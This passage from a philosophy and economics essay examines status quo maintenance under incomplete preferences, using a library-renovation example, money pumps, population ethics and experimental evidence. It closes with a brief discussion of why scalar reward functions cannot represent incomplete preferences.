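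The trustee could avoid the arithmetic by adopting status quo maintenance, the rule of keeping what one has unless the alternative is better. The main support for it so far is the intuition against destroying valuable things, which seems not to hold in general, given the case of the gardener's tulips. Mandler's defence, as Nebel describes it, is that the rule lets a person with incomplete preferences avoid missing foreseeable chances to get something she strictly prefers. This defence does not depend on existing things having any special value.

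## The rule of keeping what exists over a series of offers

Under status quo maintenance, the trustees keep the reading room they have unless the alternative is better. To apply the rule, they first have to agree which weights on character are permissible. Call that range W. In their case it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If character has a weight of w, the overall score of a room x is

S_w(x) = w × (character of x) + (1 − w) × (usefulness of x).

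Suppose the library has x and the architect offers y. The trustees switch to y if S_w(y) > S_w(x) for every w in W. Otherwise they keep x.

So they keep E when the architect offers R, with or without the better desks, because E scores higher when character has a weight of 0.6. They accept the grander design, which scores higher than E at every weight in the range. Unlike a follower of Cohen, they don't have to decide how much extra value a room has because it already exists.

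### From unknown odds to disputed weights

The rule goes back to work by the economist Truman Bewley on people who don't know the odds they face. Someone choosing health insurance may think her chance of falling ill next year is anywhere from 5 to 10 per cent. If one policy is the better buy at 5 per cent and another at 10, she can't rank them. Bewley assumed that she stays with her status quo unless she ranks something else above it, which he called inertia, as Ortoleva (2008) explains in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*. If she already has a policy, she switches only to one that does better at every probability in her range.

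Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, compare this with an older model by Robert Aumann, in which a person knows the odds but has several utility functions that assign different values to the outcomes. She prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. The trustees' case is closer to Aumann's model, since they disagree about how much panelling matters, not about any probability. Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok added a status quo to a model of this kind in *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005). According to Ortoleva, the person in their model abandons the status quo only for something that is better on every utility function in a set. The trustees follow the same rule, with weights in place of utility functions.

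Bewley assumed incomplete preferences and inertia, and worked out how people would then behave. Ortoleva instead started with conditions on people's choices, above all that if someone prefers an option when it is not her status quo, she strictly prefers it when it is. He proved that a person who meets these conditions acts as if she had a range of probabilities and gave up her status quo only for an option that was better under all of them. The proof concerns behaviour, so it leaves open whether anyone ought to choose this way.

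The trustees need another instruction if two designs are both better than E. Suppose a rival architect proposes a room rated 8 for character and 7.5 for usefulness, which scores 7.7 at one end of the range and 7.8 at the other. It is better than E and on a par with the grander design. In Gerasimou's (2012) *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, the chooser moves to an option that is better than the status quo and no worse than anything else available, so the trustees may take either design. Ortoleva assumes that a status quo worse than both options should not affect the choice between them. On that assumption, someone whose default dinner is pet food should choose between a French and an Italian restaurant just as she would without that default.

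But when the two designs arrive a year apart, the trustees accept the first and then refuse the second, because the first is now the status quo. The room they end up with therefore depends on which design was offered first.

### Trading down to a worn version of E

The main argument for the rule is based on what can happen if the trustees instead accept any offer that is not worse than what they have. Suppose they replace E with R, and the builders carefully take down the old panelling and store it in a shed, where it warps a little. A few years later, the builders offer to put the old room back, which would now rate 8.5 for character and 5 for usefulness.

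| Room | Character | Usefulness | Score with 0.4 on character | Score with 0.6 on character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| R | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Worn E | 8.5 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |

R is not worse than E, so the trustees may exchange E for R. The worn room is not worse than R, so they may then exchange R for the worn room. But the worn room is E with slight damage, so after two rebuildings they have a room that is worse than the one they started with on every permissible weighting.

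If the panelling loses another half-point on each round trip, the trustees can make the trip four times and end with a 7 for character. They would refuse a fifth, because an old room rated 6.5 for character would be worse than R on every weighting. If R also deteriorated between exchanges, the trading could continue, and the library could gradually end up close to having a room with R's 4 for character and E's 5 for usefulness.

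Philosophers and economists call a series like this a money pump, because in the usual version the victim pays a small sum at each exchange. The classic victim has cyclic preferences, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so at every step she wants the exchange and will pay for it. The trustees, by contrast, never prefer the next room, and could stop at any point without acting against a preference. The example therefore shows that their lax rule allows the loss, but not that they will suffer it.

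Status quo maintenance prevents it at the first step, since R is not better than E. Under this rule, the trustees switch only when the new room scores higher than the old one at every weight in W. So however many offers they receive, they end up with either their original room or one that scores higher at every weight in W. They don't have to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones.

### Mandler's case for the status quo

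In *Economics without Preferences* (2025), Mandler uses this protection to defend ordinary behaviour. He describes people who are "of several minds" about a trade-off and who approve a change only when all their conflicting attitudes favour it. They can still identify some goals, such as having more money, and arbitrary choices between options they can't rank would put those goals at risk. Mandler calls sticking to the status quo the most obvious way to remove that risk. On this view, much of what behavioural economists call status quo bias is what sensible people without complete preferences should do.

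Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, contrasted this with the more usual explanation, that people's preferences change with what they own. Economists who accept that explanation treat the same person with different possessions as several agents. He objected that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves her better or worse off. In the library example, the trustees would have one set of preferences when they own E and another when they own R, and there would be no special reason to use either set to judge whether the final exchange for the worn room had left them worse off. If their preferences are instead incomplete but unchanging, the same range of weights applies throughout, and the worn room is worse than E under every weight in that range.

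The same range explains why people often demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. One point of character is worth 1.5 points of usefulness at a weight of 0.6, and about 0.67 at a weight of 0.4. A trustee who follows the rule will therefore give up a point of character only for more than 1.5 points of usefulness, but will give up less than about 0.67 points of usefulness to gain one. Mandler points out that environmental surveys find a similar gap, with people rating the harm from a little more pollution far above the benefit of a little more cleanup.

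He also concludes that a person's decisions may not reveal her preferences, since someone who keeps the status quo because she can't judge may not think it better than the alternatives. A vote for E under this rule is therefore no evidence that the trustees think E is the better room.

### Rules that prevent the loss without favouring E

The trustees lose out only if they make both exchanges, so a rule that blocks the second would protect them just as well. Suppose they may accept any offer that is not worse than their present room or any room they have already given up or turned down. They may then replace E with R, but they must refuse the builders' later offer of the worn room, because it is worse than E, which they gave up.

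Broome's point about disowning past choices leads to a similar result, since the trustees can't accept the worn room without disowning their vote for R over E. Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, and Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, likewise argue that people with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by considering the options they have passed up.

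Trustees could also settle on one permissible weight and never change it. Trustees who adopt 0.42 score E at 6.68, R at 6.90 and the worn room at 6.47, so they build R and keep it. Trustees who adopt 0.5 keep E. Neither board can suffer the loss, although each chose its weight arbitrarily.

| Rule | Offer of R to a library that has E | Later offer of the worn E | Room at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
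| Accept anything not worse than the present room | May accept | May accept | E, R or the worn E |
| Status quo maintenance | Refuse | Refuse | E |
| Also refuse anything worse than a room given up or turned down | May accept | Refuse | E or R |
| Adopt a weight of 0.42 and keep to it | Accept | Refuse | R |

Only the first rule lets the trustees end up with the worn room. The danger of the money pump is therefore a reason to be consistent over time, which the trustees can do either by keeping E or by building R and refusing to go back.

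A defender of status quo maintenance can reply that it guarantees a final room at least as good as E on every permissible weighting, whereas the history-sensitive rule guarantees only that the room is at least as good on one. This matters to someone who thinks, as Forrester does, that one weight is correct but nobody knows which. If that weight is 0.55, swapping E for R lowers the library's score from 7.2 to 6.25.

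But if the correct weight is 0.41, a library that keeps E has 6.64 when it could have had 6.95. The stronger guarantee prevents the trustees from falling below their starting point, but it also makes them miss improvements. To prefer that guarantee, they need a reason to mind a loss from their present position more than an equally large missed gain. Cohen offered such a reason, and Quigley's appeal to attachment is another, but the money pump doesn't provide one.

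By refusing R, the trustees may also miss something they would all recognise as a gain. Suppose that, once R is built, a donor will pay for an annex that raises it to 6 for character and 10 for usefulness. Trustees who apply status quo maintenance one offer at a time never build R, so they never get the annex, while trustees who follow the history-sensitive rule may build R and then accept the annex. If they knew about the donor in advance, they could compare E with R plus the annex and start building. It is just as easy to imagine a donor who would improve E, but only if it is still standing.

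Status quo maintenance has a practical advantage, because the trustees need to know only which room they have. Under the history-sensitive rule, they need a record of everything the library has given up or turned down, and boards change and lose their minutes. It may also seem odd that, under the history-sensitive rule, two libraries with the same room and the same values respond differently to the worn panelling because only one of them once had E. Under status quo maintenance, they would give the same answer. A library's history matters under that rule only because it determines which room the library has now.

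### When R came first

A second library has the same readers and the same range of weights, but it built R long ago, and its architect now offers to replace R with E. When character has a weight of 0.4, E scores 6.6 and R scores 7.0, so the trustees keep R. The same rule that protects the panelling in the first library therefore protects the sockets in the second. A trustee who wants to save E because it is E, or because it is old, can use the rule only because her library happens to have E already. If it had built R instead, her colleague could have used the rule against her.

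The two libraries need not stay different. Trustees who have R would accept better desks, while trustees who have E would refuse R even with those desks. But both boards would accept the grander design, because it is better than either room. The starting point matters as long as the offers are middling ones that no board has to accept.

Anyone who watched these choices and took them to reveal preferences would find a cycle:

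- Trustees who have the worn room keep it when the architect offers R.
- Trustees who have R keep it when he offers E.
- Trustees who have the worn room exchange it for E.

The trustees seem to prefer the worn room to R, R to E, and E to the worn room. But nobody can lead them through this cycle, because the only exchange they ever make is from the worn room to E. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, distinguishes people's choices from their tastes. As Nielsen and Rigotti describe the model, choices are complete but may be intransitive, while tastes are transitive but may be incomplete.

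Each board also has to agree on its status quo. If the trustees have signed a contract for R but not yet touched the panelling, one could say that the status quo is E and another that it is a library committed to R. The calculation can't settle this, and the trustees would vote differently depending on the answer.

### Testing for incomplete preferences

Mandler's defence applies to people only if their preferences are incomplete, and the fact that they keep what they have doesn't establish that. Loss aversion, the tendency to count a loss for more than an equal gain, is the obvious alternative explanation. Suppose a trustee has complete preferences, with fixed weights of 0.4 on character and 0.6 on usefulness, but counts every loss double. If she replaced E with R, she would lose five points of character, which she counts as 4.0, and gain four points of usefulness, worth 2.4, so she refuses.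 If she had R, moving to E would mean a loss she counts as 4.8 and a gain worth 2.0, so she would refuse that too. She therefore behaves like a trustee who follows status quo maintenance.

Gal uses this overlap in *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*. He points out that the findings loss aversion was meant to explain, such as people's reluctance to sell what they own, also involve a choice between the status quo and change. If people have fuzzy preferences and act only when they have a motive to, they will tend to keep what they have, and loss aversion is not needed to explain the findings. Ortoleva describes an experiment that fits this account, in which Roca and colleagues (2006) gave people a bet with unknown odds and offered to exchange it for one with known odds. People usually avoid unknown odds, but these subjects tended to keep the bet they had. Loss-averse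 people might do the same, so the result does not decide between the explanations.

The two trustees would respond differently if nobody yet owned either room. On an empty site there is nothing to lose, so the loss-averse trustee would choose R, by 7.0 to 6.6. The trustee with incomplete preferences would still be unable to rank the plans. In several experiments of this form, experimenters offer participants two things they don't own and look for signs that the participants can't rank them. The experimenters then have to distinguish this inability from indifference.

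In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) gave students 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. One urn's mixture was unknown throughout, while the other's was known and ran from all red to all black in steps of five balls. Students could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns" and let a fair random device choose. The experiment applies the small-improvement argument. A change of five balls should break a tie, so someone who is merely indifferent should tick this option at most once.

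After Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who had made plainly inferior choices, 35 students remained, and 48 per cent of them had ticked the box for the random device at least twice. When a sure payment of €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only about 10 per cent of a different group ticked it that often, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Attachment to the status quo can't explain the answers either, because the random device was not the default or anyone's status quo.

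Some students may just have liked leaving the choice to chance. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) tested this in a further experiment, reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. Of the people whose choices had not fitted the standard models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising. The rest behaved in a way consistent with both.

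Nielsen and Rigotti asked 639 online subjects more directly. The subjects compared pairs of gambles whose payouts depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, they could rank one gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated each subject's preferences from these answers and chose a gamble for them in a question they had not seen. It ignored the pairs they said they couldn't rank, so they had a reason not to guess.

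Thirty-nine per cent of the subjects said at least once that they didn't know how they ranked two gambles, but subjects gave this answer in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. They seem to have meant something other than indifference. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. They also tended to report indifference when the gambles had similar payouts, and to say they didn't know when the gambles were further apart. Two nearly identical rooms are like the similar gambles, while E and R are like the ones further apart.

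The subjects also answered every question in a version that forced them to pick a gamble. In 14 per cent of the cases where they had earlier stated a strict preference, they now picked the other gamble. These reversals were most common for the pairs that other subjects had said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8. If every reversal is a sign of incompleteness, 98 per cent of the subjects had incomplete preferences. But Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that random variation in choice could also produce reversals, so the 39 per cent figure is safer.

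Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from imprecise tastes. Subjects who were certain of the odds reported gaps almost as often as those who weren't (36 per cent compared with 43), and the share hardly changed when the researchers told new subjects the exact odds. The trustees' difficulty is similar, because it would remain even if they knew everything about how readers would use each room.

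Gambles for a few dollars are very different from panelling, but there is also some evidence about ordinary goods. In an experiment with headsets that Nielsen and Rigotti summarise, 35 per cent of the subjects paid a small cost to put off their choice. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports that, for most people who defer, a model with incomplete preferences explains their choices better than standard rational choice does. Gerasimou points out that deferring isn't the same as keeping what one has. Someone who can't choose between two insurance policies may put off the decision and stay uninsured, while someone who already holds one of them may compare the two and keep it, as the trustees do.

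Gaps in preferences do not explain everyone's choices. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment without risk in which people could select several items from each menu. The choices of nearly 60 per cent of them fitted one of three models of stable preferences that allow for indifference, gaps or both, and these people's preferences typically included much real indifference.

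In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) criticise Nielsen and Rigotti's method because honest answers were not guaranteed to serve subjects best, and because subjects could not teach the algorithm that they preferred to randomise. In their own experiment, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger. The students could divide a bet between the shapes, and they stated the odds at which they would swap each bet for a lottery, either as a single figure or as a range. Halevy and colleagues worked out which combinations of answers a person with complete preferences could give, even under very weak assumptions about those preferences.

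The students divided their bets in 63 per cent of the rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of those cases, and complete preferences that favour hedging could explain another 38 per cent. Neither could explain the remaining 30 per cent. Halevy and colleagues treat that figure as a minimum estimate of incompleteness, because people with incomplete preferences may also happen to choose in ways that look complete.

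They also compared a pair of squares with a pair of rectangles that had practically the same areas. Students picked the larger shape about equally often in both cases, but their answers for the rectangles were harder to reconcile with complete preferences (28 per cent of rounds, against 19 for the squares). Comparing rectangles requires combining two lengths, while squares can be compared by one, and this seems to create difficulties beyond those caused by closeness in size. The trustees similarly have to combine character and usefulness.

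One of the rectangles was larger, however, and the students could not rank their bets because they could not see which. A ruler would have settled the matter. People can thus have incomplete preferences over options that do have a ranking, as Forrester thinks the trustees do. The experiments support Mandler's account of how people choose, but they don't support the trustee's denial that R is better, which is a claim about the rooms.

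## What the rule does with large packages and uncertain outcomes

Status quo maintenance is the rule of keeping what one has unless the alternative is better. A library that follows it loses little when the offer is one new reading room. It can lose much more when a single proposal changes many things at once, because a part that nobody can rank may stop people from accepting definite gains in the rest.

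Suppose a city has ten branch libraries with rooms like E, and the council considers a plan to replace all ten rooms with rooms like R. The plan would also raise the ratings of the dingy rooms at six other branches from 4 to 6 for both character and usefulness. Assume that the city's total is the sum of its rooms' scores. The changes at those six branches then add 12 points, two per room at any weight.

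When character has a weight of w, R's score minus E's is 4 − 9w. This runs from +0.4 at a weight of 0.4 to −1.4 at a weight of 0.6. A plan that replaces n rooms like E and adds a definite gain g therefore changes the total by

g + n(4 − 9w),

and it is better on every permissible weighting only if g > 1.4n.

With ten rooms, the gain has to exceed 14 points. The six dingy rooms provide only 12, so the plan falls two points short at a weight of 0.6. Under the rule, the council must refuse the whole plan, including six improvements that nobody disputes. Eight dingy rooms would provide 16 points, which is enough. The threshold grows with the number of replacements, so a plan for a hundred rooms could include 139 points of undisputed gains and still fail.

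The direction of the changes also matters. If the plan replaced E with R in five branches and R with E in five others, the differences would cancel at every weight, and any definite gain would make the plan better. A city that started with ten rooms like R could exchange them for rooms like E if the rest of the plan added more than 4 points, because R never scores more than 0.4 points above E.

An unranked part can also offset a definite loss. If the plan replaced the ten rooms and made other branches worse by three points in total, it would still be one point ahead at a weight of 0.4. The council would refuse this plan under status quo maintenance but could accept it under the laxer rule, which allows any option that is not worse.

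### Broome on greedy neutrality

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this behaviour "greedy". He examines the common intuition that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, at least if her life is neither terrible nor extremely good. The addition can't leave the world exactly as good as before, because a world where the extra person is better off is better than one where she is worse off, and they can't both be equal to the original. Anyone who wants to keep the intuition must say that the worlds with and without her are incommensurable.

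Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, illustrates the difficulty with levels of well-being for three people.

| World | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | Does not exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose that adding someone at level 1 or level 3 is neutral. Then B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because Cain gains two points while Eve loses only one, and the result is more equal. So C is not worse than A, even though it differs from A only in a loss to Eve and the neutral addition of Cain. One would expect a bad change and a neutral change to be bad overall. Broome describes neutrality as "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

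Broome thinks this leads to absurd results for large policies. Global warming will kill many people, but it will also make the population larger or smaller for centuries. If changes in population are neutral in this greedy way, they will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, and global warming will turn out not to be bad. Working out the costs and benefits of a tax reform would also be pointless, since taxes affect how many people are born. He concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of well-being.

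Rabinowicz replies that a neutral change makes the world neither better nor worse on its own, but that this doesn't entitle people to ignore it when they evaluate it together with other changes. This seems right about the reading rooms. At a weight of 0.6, replacing E with R loses 1.4 points, so it can offset a gain of one point elsewhere.

He also points out that Broome's own theory has a similar consequence. Broome holds that there is a single neutral level but that its exact position is vague. Suppose Adam and Eve fall from levels 30 and 40 to level 3, while a hundred people come into existence at level 3. Broome adds up how far each life is above the neutral level. If that level is 3, the original world scores 64 and the new world 0, but if it is 1, the original world scores 68 and the new world 204. When both levels are acceptable, it is indeterminate which world is better.

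Greediness therefore makes the rule more restrictive, but does not refute incommensurability. In the city's case, at least, a large enough gain is enough to decide between the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme possibility, persistent parity, in which two options remain on a par however much of some good one adds to one of them. Chang finds this generally implausible, but thinks it may occur when people compare a population with a much larger one whose members are slightly worse off.

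### Cost-benefit tests with bands of valuations

Mandler describes a parallel problem in economics, which arises because people would pay less for a little more of a good than they would demand for giving a little up. Suppose the residents around a lake would pay $40 in total for slightly cleaner water, but would want $100 to accept slightly dirtier water. If cleaning the lake a little more costs $70, the clean-up fails the cost-benefit test. Letting the lake get a little dirtier also fails, because it would save $70 and cost the residents $100. The test therefore supports keeping the present level, but it would also support keeping any other level at which the cost of a further clean-up lay between $40 and $100.

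As a result, according to Mandler, wide ranges of environmental quality pass the test. When such ranges are common, many allocations of goods count as efficient. Sometimes all of them do, including those produced by policies that every economist would consider distorting. Economists have often avoided this problem by using the lowest valuations people report, which gives them definite recommendations but biases their advice against public goods such as clean water.

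Although Mandler defends status quo maintenance as a way for individuals to protect themselves, he does not want governments to accept whatever policies they inherit. He proposes judging policies without reference to preferences. A government could, for example, compensate people so that they can still make the trades they made before the change, which he thinks would leave them without a credible objection. In the library example, the council might promise every reader that she can keep using a room like her current one. The council would then have to keep some of the old rooms, which would change the plan as well as the way the council judges it.

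### Three ways to loosen the rule

The council could narrow the range of weights. If it allowed only weights from 0.43 to 0.46, R would trail E by at most 0.14, and a plan for ten rooms would need a gain of just over 1.4 instead of 14. But a plan for a hundred rooms would still need a gain of just over 14. Only a single permissible weight would remove the problem, just as only a single neutral level avoids greediness in Broome's case.

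Narrowing the range also weakens the original defence of E. R with better desks scores higher than E at every weight between 0.43 and 0.46, so the trustee could no longer refuse it by denying that it is better.

Population raises a similar difficulty. If the single neutral level is where lives begin to be worth living, a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If the level is higher, adding some miserable people can be better than adding many more whose lives are worth living but fall below it. Rabinowicz notes that letting the level be vague over a range helps Broome avoid choosing between these results.

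A different response is to let the council accept a plan that comes close to being better. The plan with a gain of 12 scores higher than the existing arrangement at every weight up to about 0.578, which is 89 per cent of the range. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" than another if it ranks higher in nearly all permissible orderings. The trouble is that "almost better" is not transitive. They give an example with four options and three orderings:

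| Ordering | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Option 3 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 4 |
| 2 | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 4 | Option 3 |
| 3 | Option 1 | Option 4 | Option 3 | Option 2 |

Options 2, 3 and 4 each rank above the option before them in two of the three orderings. Someone who accepted any offer with a two-thirds majority would therefore move from option 1 to option 2, then to 3, then to 4, although option 1 ranks above option 4 in every ordering. With a stricter majority threshold, the same problem can arise in a longer series. With ten options, each can rank above the one before it in eight of nine orderings while the last ranks below the first in all nine.

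This can't happen to the council if it considers only two values and one range of weights. A plan that scores higher over more than half of that range must also score higher at the midpoint, 0.5, so each plan in a series of them raises the score there. But with three values and three permissible weightings, the library's designs could fit the table exactly, and the council would lose the protection that made status quo maintenance attractive.

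Hájek and Rabinowicz developed these degrees to resist an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument goes through a series of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the last. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that some of these populations are only almost better than the ones before them. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, ask how people should choose in such cases. If people ought to choose an option that ranks higher in every permissible ordering but one, as seems plausible, then a version of the argument about what people ought to choose leads to the same conclusion.

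It is also unclear how the council should count the weightings. Some may be more reasonable than others, and Hájek and Rabinowicz allow those to count for more. But they decide how much each one counts by fitting the value judgements that people already accept, which won't help a council whose members disagree about the plan.

The remaining suggestion is to judge each component separately. If the council can improve the dingy rooms without changing the panelled ones, it should do so. But this doesn't solve the problem if one grant pays for everything and the council must accept or reject the whole plan.

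The council might then approve any package in which at least one component is better and none is worse. That would let it replace ten panelled rooms to gain one new lamp, even though the city would lose about 14 points at a weight of 0.6. Hedden showed with Ann's and Ben's careers that this kind of reasoning can also rank plans in a circle.

The council also cannot insist that every component be better. Suppose one branch has E and another has R. The council could give the first R with extra sockets and the second E with extra sockets. Neither branch's new room would be better than its old one, so a council that judged branch by branch would refuse. Yet the city would have the same two rooms, each with more sockets, which is better on every weighting if the cost of the work is negligible.

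Judging components separately can also miss how they affect one another. Hájek and Rabinowicz note that the importance of one criterion may depend on how the options perform on the others. Similarly, demolishing the last panelled room in the city may be worse than demolishing the first of ten.

### Hare's coin toss

A puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare has the same structure as the exchange between the two branches, with a coin toss in place of the branches. Doody (2019) presents it using holidays in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Someone can't rank a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change this. A coin toss decides which voucher goes into a larger box and which into a regular one, and she doesn't see the result. Someone else then adds a dollar to the larger box.

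| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger box | Skiing and a dollar | Beach and a dollar |
| Take the regular box | Beach | Skiing |

Suppose the regular box is already hers and she may exchange it. She would be giving up the beach for skiing and a dollar if the coin landed heads, or skiing for the beach and a dollar if it landed tails. She doesn't prefer the exchange in either case, so if she applies status quo maintenance state by state, she keeps the regular box.

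She could instead compare the overall prospects. Each box gives her an even chance of either holiday, and the larger one adds a dollar. The larger box has the higher expected value however she might come to rank the holidays. The same is true if the prizes are E and R and the bonus is a few extra sockets. Exchanging then raises the expected score from 6.8 to 6.86 at a weight of 0.4, and from 6.7 to 6.74 at a weight of 0.6.

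Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, report that Hare saw powerful arguments on both sides. If the person choosing could look inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, so it seems permissible to act as her better-informed self would. But the extra dollar gives her a reason to take the larger box, and she knows of no reason to take the regular one instead. Hare also compares a game with only one box, which contains one of the two prizes and can be taken with or without a dollar. The player must obviously take the dollar, and the odds of each outcome are the same as in the puzzle. Hare tentatively favours prospectism, on which an option is permissible only if it has the highest expected value on at least one way of completing the person's preferences. Under prospectism, she must take the larger box.

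Bales and colleagues disagree. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits any option whose outcome in every state is no worse than those of the alternatives, so it permits the regular box. They think a rational person may treat the games differently because taking the dollar gives a better outcome however the coin landed in the game with one box, but never does in the game with two.

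They also reject the argument that only the dollar gives her a reason. In their counterexample, a charity offers two boxes to someone whose house has burnt down. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for casual clothes, and a coin toss decides which box holds which voucher. The right-hand box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit as well.

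| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit-shop voucher, suit and a dollar | Casual voucher and a dollar |
| Left | Casual voucher and suit | Suit-shop voucher |

He would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any other outcome, because he could dress comfortably at home and still impress his managers. He should therefore take the left-hand box. But counting the items separately favors the right-hand box, because both boxes give him the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand one has a dollar. This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item, but not to prospectism, since the boxes offer different combinations and a prospectist can also choose the left.

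Doody defends Hare against Competitiveness before raising a different objection. If two options have equally good outcomes in every state, they are effectively interchangeable, so it makes sense to permit both. Options whose outcomes are on a par are not interchangeable. Someone who took the larger box could cite the dollar as her reason, but any reason for taking the regular box would apply equally to the larger one.

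The objection comes from a variant in which she can pay ten cents for the larger box or roll a die for free, getting the regular box on one of the six numbers and the larger box on the other five. If she pays, she is certain to get 90 cents along with a holiday. If she rolls, she has a five-sixths chance of a dollar instead. The holidays are equally likely either way, so if she values small sums in proportion to their size, prospectism requires her to pay. But compared with paying, rolling gives her either the same holiday and ten cents more or the other holiday, which is on a par with it. Doody argues that an option that can't turn out worse and will probably turn out better must at least be permissible.

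The obvious compromise is to require the larger box in the original puzzle and permit the roll in the variant, but Doody admits that this also has odd results. If the larger box contains a few dollars, adding a dollar to the regular box would not make it permissible to take. Adding a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars would, even for someone who prefers the dollar to the ticket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is little consensus about the puzzle.

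The number of similar choices a public body faces seems important. If a government made ten thousand exchanges like the one with E, R and the sockets, each with its own coin toss, the differences between the rooms would largely cancel out and the benefits of the sockets would add up. The government would be more than 99 per cent certain of a better total on every permissible weighting. If it refused each exchange because it was unranked state by state, it would almost certainly miss a definite improvement. Somebody who faces the choice only once can't rely on the differences cancelling out.

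Comparing states one at a time causes trouble even when all the values are commensurable. In *Better difference-making views*, St. Jules criticises people who compare each option with a default and are risk averse about the difference they make. Suppose doing nothing would lead to a tornado in one of two equally likely states, and acting would lead to one only in the other. The odds of a tornado are the same either way, but these people prefer to do nothing, even if acting is slightly better on average. Almost any act could have unforeseen effects like these, so a council that demanded an improvement in every possible state would refuse almost everything, even if it could rank every pair of rooms.

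### Which default to keep

The rule also needs a baseline. A signed contract for R already left two candidates for the status quo, and work done in stages can add a third. Suppose the trustees have a policy of modernising the old reading room bay by bay. The builders have a contract for half the bays but haven't started, and the trustees would have to sign another contract for the rest.

| Baseline | What the trustees do | Resulting room | Score with 0.4 on character | Score with 0.6 on character |
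|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room alone | Cancel the contract | E | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Do nothing | Let the contract run out | Half-modernised, rated 6.5 and 7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Continue present policy | Sign the second contract | R | 7.0 | 6.0 |

No two of these rooms can be ranked, because their order at a weight of 0.4 is reversed at 0.6. The rule therefore requires the trustees to keep whichever baseline they adopt. The baseline is also ambiguous in climate policy, because leaving the climate unchanged would take large changes in what people do, while continuing present policy changes the climate.

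St. Jules thinks that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to treat any of these baselines as special. The worry is clearest when the baseline is a plan. A person with a recurring donation to charity can treat the donation as her default and reconsidering it as an action that carries risks. She will then tend to keep giving to the same charity merely because she once set up the payment.

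The arguments for the rule don't all support the same baseline. Cohen's concern for existing valuable things favours keeping the room as it is, even though the trustees would have to act to do so. The protection against trading down works with any baseline the trustees hold fixed, so it gives them no reason to choose E over the half-modernised room or R.

One of St. Jules's suggestions is to treat each option as the default in turn, and to reject an option only if another does at least as well in all of these comparisons and better in at least one. This would avoid an arbitrary choice of baseline, but the trustee who wants to keep E would lose the advantage she hoped the rule would give her.

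## What a single numerical objective does with options that cannot be ranked

The trustees can decline to rank E and R, but a computer program that always picks the highest-scoring option can't. Engineers build many AI systems around a scalar objective, a goal expressed as a single number to maximize.

Let U(x) be the number that such a system gives to an outcome x. If a higher number means better and the same number means equally good, every pair of outcomes has a ranking, just as every pair of rooms did under the trustees' weighted sum. This would be true even if an engineer assigned the numbers at random.

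Conversely, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences over a countable set of items, a result for which *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) cites the economist Gérard Debreu. A single score can therefore represent a ranking of such a set exactly when the ranking covers every pair of items.

### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward as it acts and learns to collect more of it. The reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of this reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call this hypothesis a dogma, though they also credit it with many of the field's most celebrated results.

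Their criticism relies on a 2023 analysis by Bowling and colleagues, who made the hypothesis precise. They defined a goal as a preference relation over outcomes, and said a reward function captures the goal if it ranks agents in the same order as the preferences do. They proved that a reward function that depends only on the current situation can capture the preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns timing. One of the four is completeness, so a designer whose preferences leave some pair of outcomes unranked cannot express them in a reward function of this kind.

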